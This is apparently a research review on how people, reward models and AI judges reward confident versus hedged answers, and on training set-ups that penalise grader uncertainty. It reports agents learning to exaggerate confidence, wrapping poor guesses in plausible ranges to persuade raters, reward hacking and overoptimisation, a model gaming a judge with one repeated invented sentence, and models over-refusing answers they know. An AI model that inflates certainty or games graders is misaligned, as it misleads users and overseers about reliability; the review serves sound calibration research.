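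Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how advisers worded their advice. In some studies, they predicted that day's sports games, and their advice was always good because it drew on betting markets. Some advisers opened with "I am not sure", and others didn't. In a separate comparison, some named a winner, while others gave a probability, called one team "more likely" to win or gave a range for the total score. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed.

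Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, but not to advisers whose advice itself expressed uncertainty, and they rated some of the latter higher than advisers who made flat predictions. When participants chose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception was the word "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it. The reason is unclear, since "more likely" is hardly more precise and participants did not dislike it.

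If the result carries over to code review, a reviewer would mark down "I am not sure this patch works" but not "this patch fixed the crash on nine of the ten systems I tried". It may not carry over to questions with settled answers, such as the name of a country's capital. An adviser who gives an answer to that question a 57% chance of being right is admitting ignorance, whereas a probability is the best any adviser can offer about who will win a baseball game.

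Earlier experiments also suggested that people prefer content that expresses more certainty. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whose confidence made them think the adviser knew more. The findings are compatible if people accept probabilities as a way of giving advice but take a more extreme probability as a sign of knowledge. In that case, an agent could state probabilities without being penalized and would still benefit from exaggerating them.

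### Advice with money at stake

How people rate an adviser may not match whether they follow the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons used 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants to test whether people follow advice. In most of them, participants made their own forecasts, saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, and chose which forecast to submit. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus, and the maximum total bonus ranged from $0.90 to $3.50 across the ten sports studies.

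Some participants saw only the best guess, such as a total of 45 points in a football game. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In the sports studies, adding the interval made participants about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice over their own forecast. The effect was in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, but it was statistically significant in only five of the ten about sports. In one of the other two, participants estimated how earlier survey respondents had answered certain questions. Those answers were already settled, so people's tolerance of stated uncertainty is not limited to events that nobody could predict.

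However, adding an interval made forecasts more persuasive by about the same amount whether they were good or randomly altered. An agent could therefore make a poor guess more convincing by putting a plausible range around it.

Competition gives advisers another reason to exaggerate. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice, either competing for customers or each paired with a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both cases, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. A third study found the same effect of competition when advisers varied in quality. Developers also create a competition when they show people two answers and ask which is better. If the result applies there, comparing answers would encourage more exaggeration than rating each one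 separately.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Following the more confident person can be sensible, because people who know more usually feel surer. Psychologists call this strategy the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues tested it in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) with pairs of people who had the same interests but different evidence.

In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each saw a computer-made likeness that their partner could not see. One likeness closely resembled the suspect (strong evidence), and the other resembled nobody in particular (weak evidence). The partners could talk for up to two minutes before choosing separately. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face and nothing if they disagreed. Students with strong evidence reported an average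 confidence of 70 out of 100, compared with 57 for those with weak evidence. Students with strong evidence persuaded their partners on 61% of trials, and those with weak evidence on 32%.

In the second experiment, 82 participants judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. The partner with strong evidence prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. The raw effect was much larger than for faces, but the increase over chance was smaller, because partners with only two options often agree by chance. Based on the choices people made alone in the pilot studies, about 48% of pairs would have agreed on the right shape without talking, compared with about 5% for the right face.

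A third experiment found similar effects whether partners talked face to face or typed messages, so text can convey the cues that matter. Partners with strong evidence also typically suggested an answer first. The researchers varied the evidence rather than confidence directly, so they did not isolate confidence as the cause. In the first experiment, partners also described facial features in detail, which may explain some of the persuasion.

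The heuristic works because both partners gain from the right answer. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer who assures a customer that a car has five good years left, where the customer has reason to discount the dealer's confidence. An agent whose score rises with the evaluator's belief is closer to the dealer. They also review earlier work in which people at first took confidence as a sign of accuracy but revised their judgement after seeing a confident source make errors. Raters who compare two answers rarely get the feedback they would need to make that correction.

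People differ in how much they rely on the confidence heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people inclined to reflective thinking see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappears when the situation is highly certain. By recruiting different raters, a developer could therefore change how much certainty is rewarded.

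### When doubt raises trust

The same hedge can also have opposite effects on people with different beliefs. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read a statement that evidence either did or did not link the vaccines to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. Some also read that the evidence was uncertain, and why.

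Stated uncertainty lowered participants' trust in the information and its source when the evidence agreed with what they already believed, and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs. This pattern held whether or not participants thought the vaccines were safe. A second study, with 1,001 participants and evidence about extreme weather, found the same pattern. This may help explain why earlier studies had conflicting results on whether admitting uncertainty increases trust, although they also used different kinds of uncertainty. Dries and colleagues note that quantified error ranges seem to leave credibility unchanged, while reports of disagreement among scientists can reduce it.

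Proper scoring rules similarly reward confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, but these participants judged answers by their own beliefs instead of the actual outcome. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to sound sure when the rater agrees and doubtful when the rater disagrees, regardless of which of them is right.

### People deciding whether to rely on an AI

Users often cannot check an AI system's answers, so a hedge may be the best information they have. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to hedges by asking them difficult questions about capital cities. An AI character called Marvin offered help, and participants chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later.

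In the first experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers. They relied on about 90% of the answers that began with an expression of certainty, and on about 90% of those with a plain opening such as "The answer is". When an answer began with a hedge, they looked it up themselves about 90% of the time. An agent therefore gains nearly as much reliance by leaving out the hedge as by claiming to be certain.

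In three further experiments, each with 25 new participants, people saw whole answers and received feedback over 50 rounds. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking the answer up instead scored 0. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. When Marvin sounded certain only about right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on nearly every confident answer and almost no hedged ones. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so these figures somewhat overstate how well people did.

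Early overconfidence lowered participants' accuracy even after it stopped. In one experiment, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was well calibrated for the remaining 30. Participants made the right choice in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds and 86% of the calibrated ones. When Marvin instead hedged on five right answers, their accuracy started lower, at 66%, but rose to 98%. People who get feedback can thus learn an agent's habits, much as a Bayesian evaluator would, but they do so imperfectly after the agent has been overconfident.

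More recent experiments show that hedges help users mainly when they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI over several turns and could accept or reject what it offered. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%. In another version, the AI's internal uncertainty determined the hedges, which appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Compared with a version without hedges, acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the hedged errors and by 18 points across all correct turns, hedged or not. Neither change was statistically significant. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%.

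The way an interface displays uncertainty also affects how people use AI answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for the relations an answer describes and for the answer as a whole. Token-level uncertainty made users agree with the AI more often, and the researchers conclude that such detail can increase acceptance without helping people find errors. Relation-level uncertainty led users to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, but it did not make them agree with the AI more often. A detailed display of doubt can reassure people without giving them a better reason to trust the answer, as can confidence intervals around random forecasts.

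### What human preferences teach a reward model

Raters' reactions affect a model's training through the preference data they produce. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and emphatic phrases in the preferred and rejected responses of four datasets that had been used to train an open reward model. They found a bias against hedging but none in favour of emphasis. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly rarer in preferred responses, at 2.72% compared with 2.95%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

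The differences are small, and the responses also differed in other ways. If hedged responses were wrong more often, raters may have been right to reject them.

The raters disliked hedges only mildly, but the reward model penalized them heavily, at least in very short answers. Zhou and colleagues gave the model questions about capital cities with responses in 30 common phrasings. Plain phrasings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the usual training formula for reward models, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged phrasings corresponds to a probability of 99.7%.

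Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias when confidence was stated as a number. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models in which one response in each pair is better than the other. They added a line to each response giving a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and explained the scale in a prompt.

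When two copies of the same response differed only in that line, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the response was good or bad. When the better response carried low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the models chose the worse response much more often than they had without the scores. High confidence was an advantage here, unlike in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined. But the comparison did not include a response without a score, so it cannot show whether the models rewarded high confidence, penalized low confidence, or both.

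### Two corrections for reward models

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to correct the bias. Neither requires knowing which answers are true.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. (PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.) Each preferred or rejected response appears twice, once with high confidence and once with low confidence. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence version higher if the response was preferred and the low-confidence version higher if it was rejected. This ties confidence only to relative quality, since a preferred response may still be wrong if the alternative was worse.

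The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement from the answer, obtains a score r for what remains, and compares it with a running average, a, of recent scores. If the agent stated a confidence of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the average score is 2. An answer that scores 3 earns a reward of 3.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and 2.2 if it is 0.1. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 at 0.1. Higher confidence now raises the reward only when the answer scores above average.

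The formula is linear in the stated confidence s, so it isn't a strictly proper scoring rule. An agent does best by stating 1 if it expects an above-average score and 0 if it expects a below-average one. At s = 0 the reward equals a regardless of the answer's quality, so an agent with a weak answer can get the average reward by disclaiming it, and then gains nothing from improvements that leave it below average.

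Leng and colleagues tested both methods on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 20,480 training prompts. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. They also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B answering common-sense questions without writing out its reasoning.

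| Training | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.21 | 0.59 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| PPO with prompts asking for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77.0% |

The third row isolates the reward model's bias best. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the agent to state its confidence, and the uncorrected reward model scored the responses. Llama-3-8B's direct answers had higher calibration error than under ordinary PPO on five of the six test sets. Ordinary PPO had lower error than the starting model on four of the six.

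Both corrections reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy, and scores on two tests of general conversation and problem solving stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. The corrected models' confidence was more realistic overall, but the separation column shows that it barely improved at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics problems answered without written reasoning, Llama-3-8B was right about 10% to 12% of the time, and its calibration error stayed above 0.8 under both corrections.

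### AI judges with the correct answer in front of them

AI judges could in principle disregard an answer's tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested whether they do, using 2,000 answers to factual questions. The researchers had GPT-4o add common hedges or expressions of certainty to each answer without changing the facts, and people then checked the results. Each judge saw the question, the answer and a reference answer. The table shows how often five judges accepted the 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

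| AI judge | Plain | With added certainty | With added hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The smallest judge rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge. Hedging made it more likely to reject any answer, so its rejection rate for wrong answers also rose, from 46.8% to 87.2%. Unlike the other judges, GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. No judge accepted correct answers more often when the answers expressed certainty, which matches the pattern in the preference data.

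The researchers had people judge a sample of 100 of these answers, with three people per version. Their verdicts were right 87.3% of the time for both plain and emphatic answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones. The AI judge's results above cover only correct answers, but the people judged a random mix of right and wrong ones, so a fairer comparison is GPT-4o's accuracy across all 2,000 answers, which falls from 89.6% to 79.7% when hedges are added. The human sample was too small to exclude a difference of a few points, but it would probably have shown a drop as large as GPT-4o's.

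This is consistent with the other findings about people. Marvin's users couldn't check the answers, so they treated a hedge as evidence about whether the answer was right. The human judges had a reference answer, which made the hedge irrelevant, and they appear to have ignored it. GPT-4o had the same reference answer but still reacted to the hedge. In these experiments, people's reactions to hedges depended on what they could check, while the AI judges often didn't adjust in this way.

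The bias also varied with the task. In a second test, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, this time without a reference answer. GPT-4o chose the correct response 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. Llama-3-70B, which had almost ignored hedges in the first test, fell from 88.5% to 72.0%. So a judge that shows little bias on one kind of grading may still be biased on another.

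When both responses were hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 93.1%, almost the same as when neither was. In a comparison, a hedge harms an agent mainly when its competitor doesn't hedge. The researchers also had Llama-3-70B compare responses from GPT-4o with those from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses alone. A benchmark with such a judge could rank an honest model below a worse one that never expresses doubt.

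### Newer judges

Those judges are now several generations old. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges and reward models, some from 2025, for 12 kinds of bias. To test for assertiveness bias, the researchers took pairs of responses that people had compared. An AI model rewrote the better response to sound less confident and the worse one to sound more confident, keeping the content as similar as possible. The researchers then counted how many of each judge's originally correct choices became wrong.

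| Judge or reward model | Correct choices that became wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0, trained to be a judge | 68.4% |
| Skywork reward model v0.2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 21.6% |
| Skywork reward model V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 6.3% |

The bias has shrunk considerably in the better general-purpose judges, and it has also shrunk in some reward models. The two Skywork models have the same base model and size, so the improvement from 21.6% to 6.3% must come from how their developers trained them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues credit larger and better-filtered preference data. But several small models trained as judges were more biased than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a developer can't assume that a dedicated judge is less biased. The researchers also reduced the biases by training judges on examples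 in which tone and quality conflicted.

The remaining error rates are hard to interpret. A judge may change its choice at random when it reads a rewritten pair, which would inflate the figures. Across all the biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 choices from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so not every change reflects a preference for the worse response's style. On the other hand, the researchers kept only the rewritten pairs on which another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still made the same choice as the human. This removed pairs whose quality had changed, but it may also have removed those most likely to mislead a strong judge.

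The test also changed both responses at once, so it can't show whether a judge was penalizing doubt or rewarding emphasis. The older results suggest that the penalty for doubt explains most of the bias. None of the judges is newer than 2025, so the figures don't show how much of the bias remains in the strongest judges of late 2026.

### Added hedges and natural ones

Adding hedges to finished answers isolates a judge's reaction to wording, but the added hedges don't indicate how likely an answer is to be right, as natural hedges normally would. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked nine language models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with expressions of certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. The experiments with added hedges show that some judges mark down doubt when they shouldn't, but they can't show whether the same judges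 mark down natural hedges more than a difference in accuracy like this justifies.

To measure that, researchers would need to compare natural hedged answers with natural plain ones that are equally likely to be right. A judge that still preferred the plain ones would be responding to tone. If the preference disappeared, the judge would have been using the hedge as evidence that an answer was less likely to be right.

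Added hedges can also differ in meaning from natural ones. One altered answer in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor. A strict judge might reasonably read this as a refusal to answer. A natural hedge is often more specific, as when a coding agent notes that it hasn't tested a patch on older systems. The evaluator then knows what to check, and people tolerated doubt best when it came with such information. The tests of AI judges used general phrases of doubt, not probabilities or ranges. Leng and colleagues used numbers, but these were random scores for the whole answer, closer to "I am not sure" than to a forecast of 57%.

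The judges in these experiments also had no history with the agent. Marvin's users needed about 20 rounds of feedback to learn what its hedges meant, and then used them almost perfectly. An AI judge that reads each answer separately can't learn this way. Unless the developer tells it how often the agent's hedged answers are right, it treats an agent that hedges accurately the same as one that hedges at random.

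## Training runs in which the grader has to be sure

To find out what agents learn when the grader has to be sure, researchers have trained agents with AI judges that accept only answers they are nearly certain about, with groups of reward models whose disagreement lowers the score, and with the trained model's own certainty as the only reward. None of these set-ups lets the agent give an unsure grader separate evidence, so it can raise its score only by changing its answers.

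### A judge that accepts only near-certain answers

Yue and Vance did 814 training runs with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each run, they trained one model on 750 short factual questions and then tested it on about 750 new ones. An accepted answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0.5, and a rejected answer earned 0.

The judges had to be strict because lenient ones taught the models to answer everything. When the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted any answer it rated above 0.5, it approved 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. After training with this judge, Llama answered 18% of new questions wrong, compared with 11% after training with an answer key. At Yue and Vance's strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers, and training with the Qwen3.5 judge reduced Llama's wrong answers to 0.4%.

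Llama also stopped giving many answers it knew. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite rating that answer 0.96. Before training, Llama had named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples, but afterwards it replied "I don't know".

To measure the loss, Yue and Vance wrote a list of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all the present-day ones. After training with this judge, it refused to answer for 98% of those 187 and 1% of the present-day ones. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten most of them.

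### Twelve verdicts that decided a category

Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama had answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance tested whether so few verdicts could cause the loss. They built a grader that copied another strict judge's rejections, except on the 12 correct answers, where they set the verdicts by hand. They changed nothing else and trained each model twice per setting.

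| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen2.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test on Llama with a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The refusal rate rose from 5% when all 12 answers were accepted to 90% when all 12 were rejected, but the models abstained on only 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions.

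Abstaining earns half a mark, which helps explain why partial doubt in the judge became near-total refusal in the model. At the strictest setting, the four judges accepted between 13% and 45% of correct answers about former states, and between 54% and 92% of those about present-day ones. Answering earns more than abstaining only when acceptance is above 50%, so a model that treats each group as one kind of question should abstain on former states and answer on present-day ones. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals its own judge would have accepted. But the calculation doesn't fully explain the refusals, because with 4 of the 12 answers rejected, answering those questions correctly still earned 0.67 on average, and Llama refused 85% of the unseen ones.

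Rejecting correct answers at random does less damage than rejecting the ones a judge doubts. As a control, Yue and Vance graded with the answer key but rejected correct answers at random, often enough that the models abstained as much as those trained with judges. Llama then refused questions on 50% of the former-state capitals it knew, and Qwen2.5 on 19%. Under the four judges, Llama refused 89% to 98% and Qwen2.5 refused 53% to 82%.

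A developer who tracked only accuracy and the abstention rate would not notice that a category of answers was missing. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew, and models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. The totals were similar, but the judges changed which answers the models withheld. Former states were not the only category affected. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama withheld 83% of the answers it had reliably known, compared with 42% under random rejections and 3% under the answer key.

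### Why a jury didn't help

Combining several judges did little to cancel out their doubts, because they largely doubted the same things. Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five judges from different developers, at the same strictness. The jury rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, depending on the model. Llama then refused to give 95% of the former-state capitals it knew, and Qwen2.5 refused 85%. When one judge rejected a correct answer on this dataset, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

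Wrongly accepting answers affected the model's behaviour on new questions much less than wrongly rejecting them. A lenient judge rewarded some false answers, and the model memorised each one for its own question. In one test, the grader rewarded 35% of wrong answers, chosen with no pattern a model could detect. After training, the grader rewarded 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions but 35% to 36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

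The models had little room to fake a confident tone, because the instructions asked for only a few words. When a grader did reward the form of an answer, models carried that form over to new questions. Models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In one run, a model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. That run lacked the usual KL penalty, a deduction that grows as a model's outputs drift from those it gave before training. These cases suggest that models would also carry over a confident tone if a judge rewarded it, since a model can adopt a tone on any question.

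### A model graded by its own earlier votes

Yue and Vance also trained models without a judge or an answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 were the same, that answer served as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned any reward.

Across six combinations of model and dataset, the method averaged 0.2 points below the real answer key on a 100-point scale. Llama refused 11% of the former-state capitals it knew, and Qwen2.5 refused 9%. The method did worst with Qwen2.5 on one trivia dataset, scoring 3.4 points below the key. Qwen2.5 was overconfident on that dataset, and its answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 removed the difference, but a developer needs some labelled questions to discover that the stricter requirement helps.

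The method can work without a knowledgeable grader because very little of a grader's knowledge carries over to new questions. Models trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained model was when it voted over 32 samples. Knowledgeable graders corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. They still helped somewhat. Models trained with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own votes, and never refused to name a capital they knew.

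These findings cover only small models and short factual answers. Yue and Vance did not establish whether a judge's uncertainty spreads the same way through longer, open-ended work.

### Subtracting marks when reward models disagree

A cut-off doesn't account for how far an answer falls short. Developers who train several reward models can instead make the deduction depend on how much the scores differ. Taking the mean of the scores is the simplest way to combine them, but it makes no deduction for disagreement. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score, and variance-penalised scoring subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. Suppose four reward models score an answer 2 and a fifth scores it −1. The mean is 1.4, the worst case is −1, and the variance is 1.44, so with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 0.68.

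Hahami and colleagues derive a single formula that connects these rules:

R = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where r is a reward model's score, E is the average over the models and β controls the pessimism. As β becomes very large, R approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, R approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, R equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

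The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can give more weight to the pessimistic reward models but loses β for each unit of KL divergence, a measure of how much the new weights differ from the old. In the example with β = 1, the adversary raises the dissenting model's weight from 20% to 83%, and R is 0.43. With β = 0.2, R is −0.68, but the corresponding variance penalty gives a reward of −2.2, which is lower than any of the five scores. This can happen when the scores are far from normally distributed.

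Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as β, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately. This requires the spread of scores to match the reward models' real errors. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether the two match.

### Convex penalties without disclosure

These penalties meet the convexity condition that made disclosure worthwhile when the evaluator was accurate. The evaluator's belief here is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible scores.

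- The mean is linear in those probabilities.
- The variance is E[r²] − (E[r])², a linear term minus a convex one, so it is concave. Subtracting it gives a convex reward.
- In Hahami and colleagues' formula, the average inside the logarithm is linear, and −log is convex.
- The worst case of two beliefs mixed together is the lower of their two worst cases, which is never above the average of the two.

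If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the variance-penalised score is the uncertainty penalty V(p) itself.

Convexity leads to disclosure only if the agent can change the evaluator's belief about the same piece of work. A coding agent can do that by attaching logs to a patch. Reward models, however, apply a fixed calculation to each response, so a given response always produces the same disagreement among them. The agent can reduce the penalty only by writing a different response. Adding its working would help if the reward models had learned to check working, but any other change that makes them agree works just as well. Reward models tend to agree on responses like those in their training data, so the penalty mostly pushes the agent towards such responses.

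### What the penalties achieved in training

The first experiments were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained groups of five smaller ones to imitate it. In some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the small models' training examples, because human raters often disagree. They then looked for overoptimisation, in which the small models' scores keep rising while the large model's scores fall.

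One test used best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With noisy labels and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the worst-case and variance rules did not lead to overoptimisation, and final quality was up to about 75% higher than with one reward model. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered quality.

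*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. Groups of reward models beat single ones, especially if each model was pretrained separately, but subtracting a penalty for disagreement made little difference compared with taking the mean. The models also shared errors. After the agent was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. When it was rewarded for summary quality, its summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the group favoured these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

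Newer results suggest that a variance penalty can prevent damage without producing much improvement. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues compared the penalty with their own method, SignCert-PO, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The table shows how often a stronger model preferred the trained agent's response over one written by a person.

| Task and agent | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model, no penalty | Three reward models, variance penalty | SignCert-PO |
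|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On general instructions, training without a penalty made the agents worse, and the variance penalty kept them close to where they had started. On summaries, where ordinary training usually helped a lot, the penalty lowered the result every time. The comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to the penalty because Ono and colleagues made its three reward models smaller to keep their total size constant. Four of the penalty's six results also come from a single run.

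SignCert-PO uses one reward model and checks only whether the direction of each training adjustment is reliable. For each response, it calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the response's score across the group average, which would reverse the adjustment. If a small change would be enough, the method shrinks or reverses the adjustment. In these experiments, measuring uncertainty about the direction of an adjustment was more useful than measuring uncertainty about the size of a score.

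In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) provide more direct evidence about familiarity, although they studied best-of-n selection and not training. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical responses to school mathematics problems. The network predicts poorly when a response is unusual, so they subtracted its error from the reward. With 512 responses to choose from, the reward model alone picked a correct one 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer responses. Subtracting the error raised this to 81.1%, but choosing the most familiar response without using the reward model achieved 80.3%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the familiarity measure achieved 22.1% alone and 11.0% when combined with the reward model.

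An agent trained with a pessimistic reward can still move far from its starting point. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic instead of subtracting a separate penalty. Agents trained on it without a KL penalty moved far from their original behaviour and still performed better than agents trained with one. An agent can try unfamiliar outputs safely if the reward model has learned to give low scores to the bad ones.

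### Certainty as the whole reward

The most extreme confidence-dependent reward removes the outside grader. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for its own "self-certainty". Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from an even spread, averaged over the response:

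self-certainty = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens, U is the even spread and pᵢ is the model's distribution at token i. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61. There is no upper limit. This is payment for certainty alone, without the term in a proper scoring rule that depends on what turned out to be true.

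This kind of training worked surprisingly well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without showing it any answers. Its accuracy on a test of competition problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a model trained with the answer key. On a programming benchmark, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while that of the model trained with the key fell to 8.5%. Some of the gains probably come from learning to write coherent answers. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues note that it had produced repetitive text before training.

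He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and their limits. They show that rewards based on a model's own certainty or agreement strengthen whatever it already prefers. Suppose the reward is 1 for matching the most common answer among the model's samples and 0 otherwise. If the model gives that answer with probability p, one round of training can raise the probability to at most

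p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% can rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. Accuracy improves as long as the model's favourite answers are mostly correct, because it then gives them every time instead of some of the time.

He and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 25 mathematics problems, using one of these rewards. In 22 cases, the model's main answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong.

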